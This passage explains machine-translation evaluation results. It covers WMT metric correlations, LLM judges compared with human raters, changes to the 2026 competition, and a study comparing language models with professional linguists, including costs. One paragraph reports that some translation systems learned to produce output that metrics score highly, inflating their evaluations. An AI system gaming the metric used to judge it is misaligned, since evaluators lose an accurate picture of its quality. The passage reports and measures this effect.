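| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | .849 | .489 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | .833 | .352 |
| YiSi-1 | Translation and reference | .791 | .558 |
| chrF | Translation and reference | .789 | .554 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and reference | .709 | .539 |
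| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | .572 | .494 |

GPT-4.1 was best at comparing systems, but YiSi-1, which compares the meanings of words, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences, did better on individual segments. Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain this. The texts were fewer, longer and harder than in earlier years.

The metric Sentinel-cand was included to check whether the test was too easy. It can't assess whether a translation is accurate because it has no access to the source or a reference. It performed poorly at the system level but slightly better than GPT-4.1 at the segment level. A good segment-level result therefore isn't enough to show that a metric can detect errors of meaning.

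Some translation systems had also learned to produce text that metrics score highly. When the organisers left out the systems most likely to have done this, COMET-22's system-level result rose from .709 to .770. The organisers advise developers not to evaluate a system with a metric used to train it.

The second set of ratings made it possible to compare metrics with another person at one task, finding translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The figures combine how many of these translations each found with how many of its warnings were correct:

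| Translation from English into | Second rater | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 77% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 61% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 73% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 16% |

People did much better than the two models in the first three languages, where some systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script. In Russian, the models came out slightly ahead, but two people hardly agreed on which translations were terrible, so beating the second rater there is weak evidence that a metric is good.

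### What changed in 2026

According to WMT (2026), the next competition used contrastive ESA ratings as the standard and covered 21 language pairs. It dropped English–Korean because the organisers couldn't obtain human ratings for it. The tasks were to find the errors in a translation, predict its score and, for the first time, classify it as error-free or not.

The new task matches a practical decision, since a publisher could skip human review for translations that a metric reliably identifies as error-free. But the task depends on raters noticing the errors. In the English–Russian comparison by Popov, Negodin and colleagues, professionals using RATE marked about seven times as many errors as WMT's ESA raters. If the 2026 raters missed as many errors, a metric that correctly found a subtle one would be penalized for it.

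The references also changed. People made them by correcting machine translations, or programs generated candidates and selected the best. A reference made from one system's output may share that system's wording, which could raise the system's scores on metrics such as chrF.

### Language models and experts

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, compared language models with professional linguists on accuracy and fluency separately. Three linguists used RATE to assess two Russian translations of each of 300 English texts. The table shows how often other evaluators agreed with a linguist about which translation was better:

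| Evaluator | Accuracy | Fluency | MQM score from marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another linguist | 67.3% | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.3% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 68.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| All three models combined | 67.7% | 73.7% | 69.3% |

The combined evaluator, in which Claude merged the three models' reports, matched the linguists' judgments of accuracy and fluency about as well as another linguist did. It did worse on the ranking by marked errors. With 300 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Popov and colleagues appear to have chosen the combination after trying many others on the same texts, which would slightly inflate its results.

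Evaluating 10,000 translations would cost about $48,920 with one linguist, but only $1,720 with the combined evaluator and $85 with GPT-5.4 alone.

An evaluator can agree with a linguist more often than another linguist does. If each linguist independently picks the truly better translation 79% of the time, two of them will agree 67% of the time, as they did on accuracy. A perfect evaluator would agree with either one 79% of the time. The combined evaluator's 67.7% would then make it about as good as one linguist, with plenty of room to improve. But if the linguists share a preference unrelated to accuracy, an evaluator could exceed 79% by learning it, and these ratings couldn't reveal the mistake.
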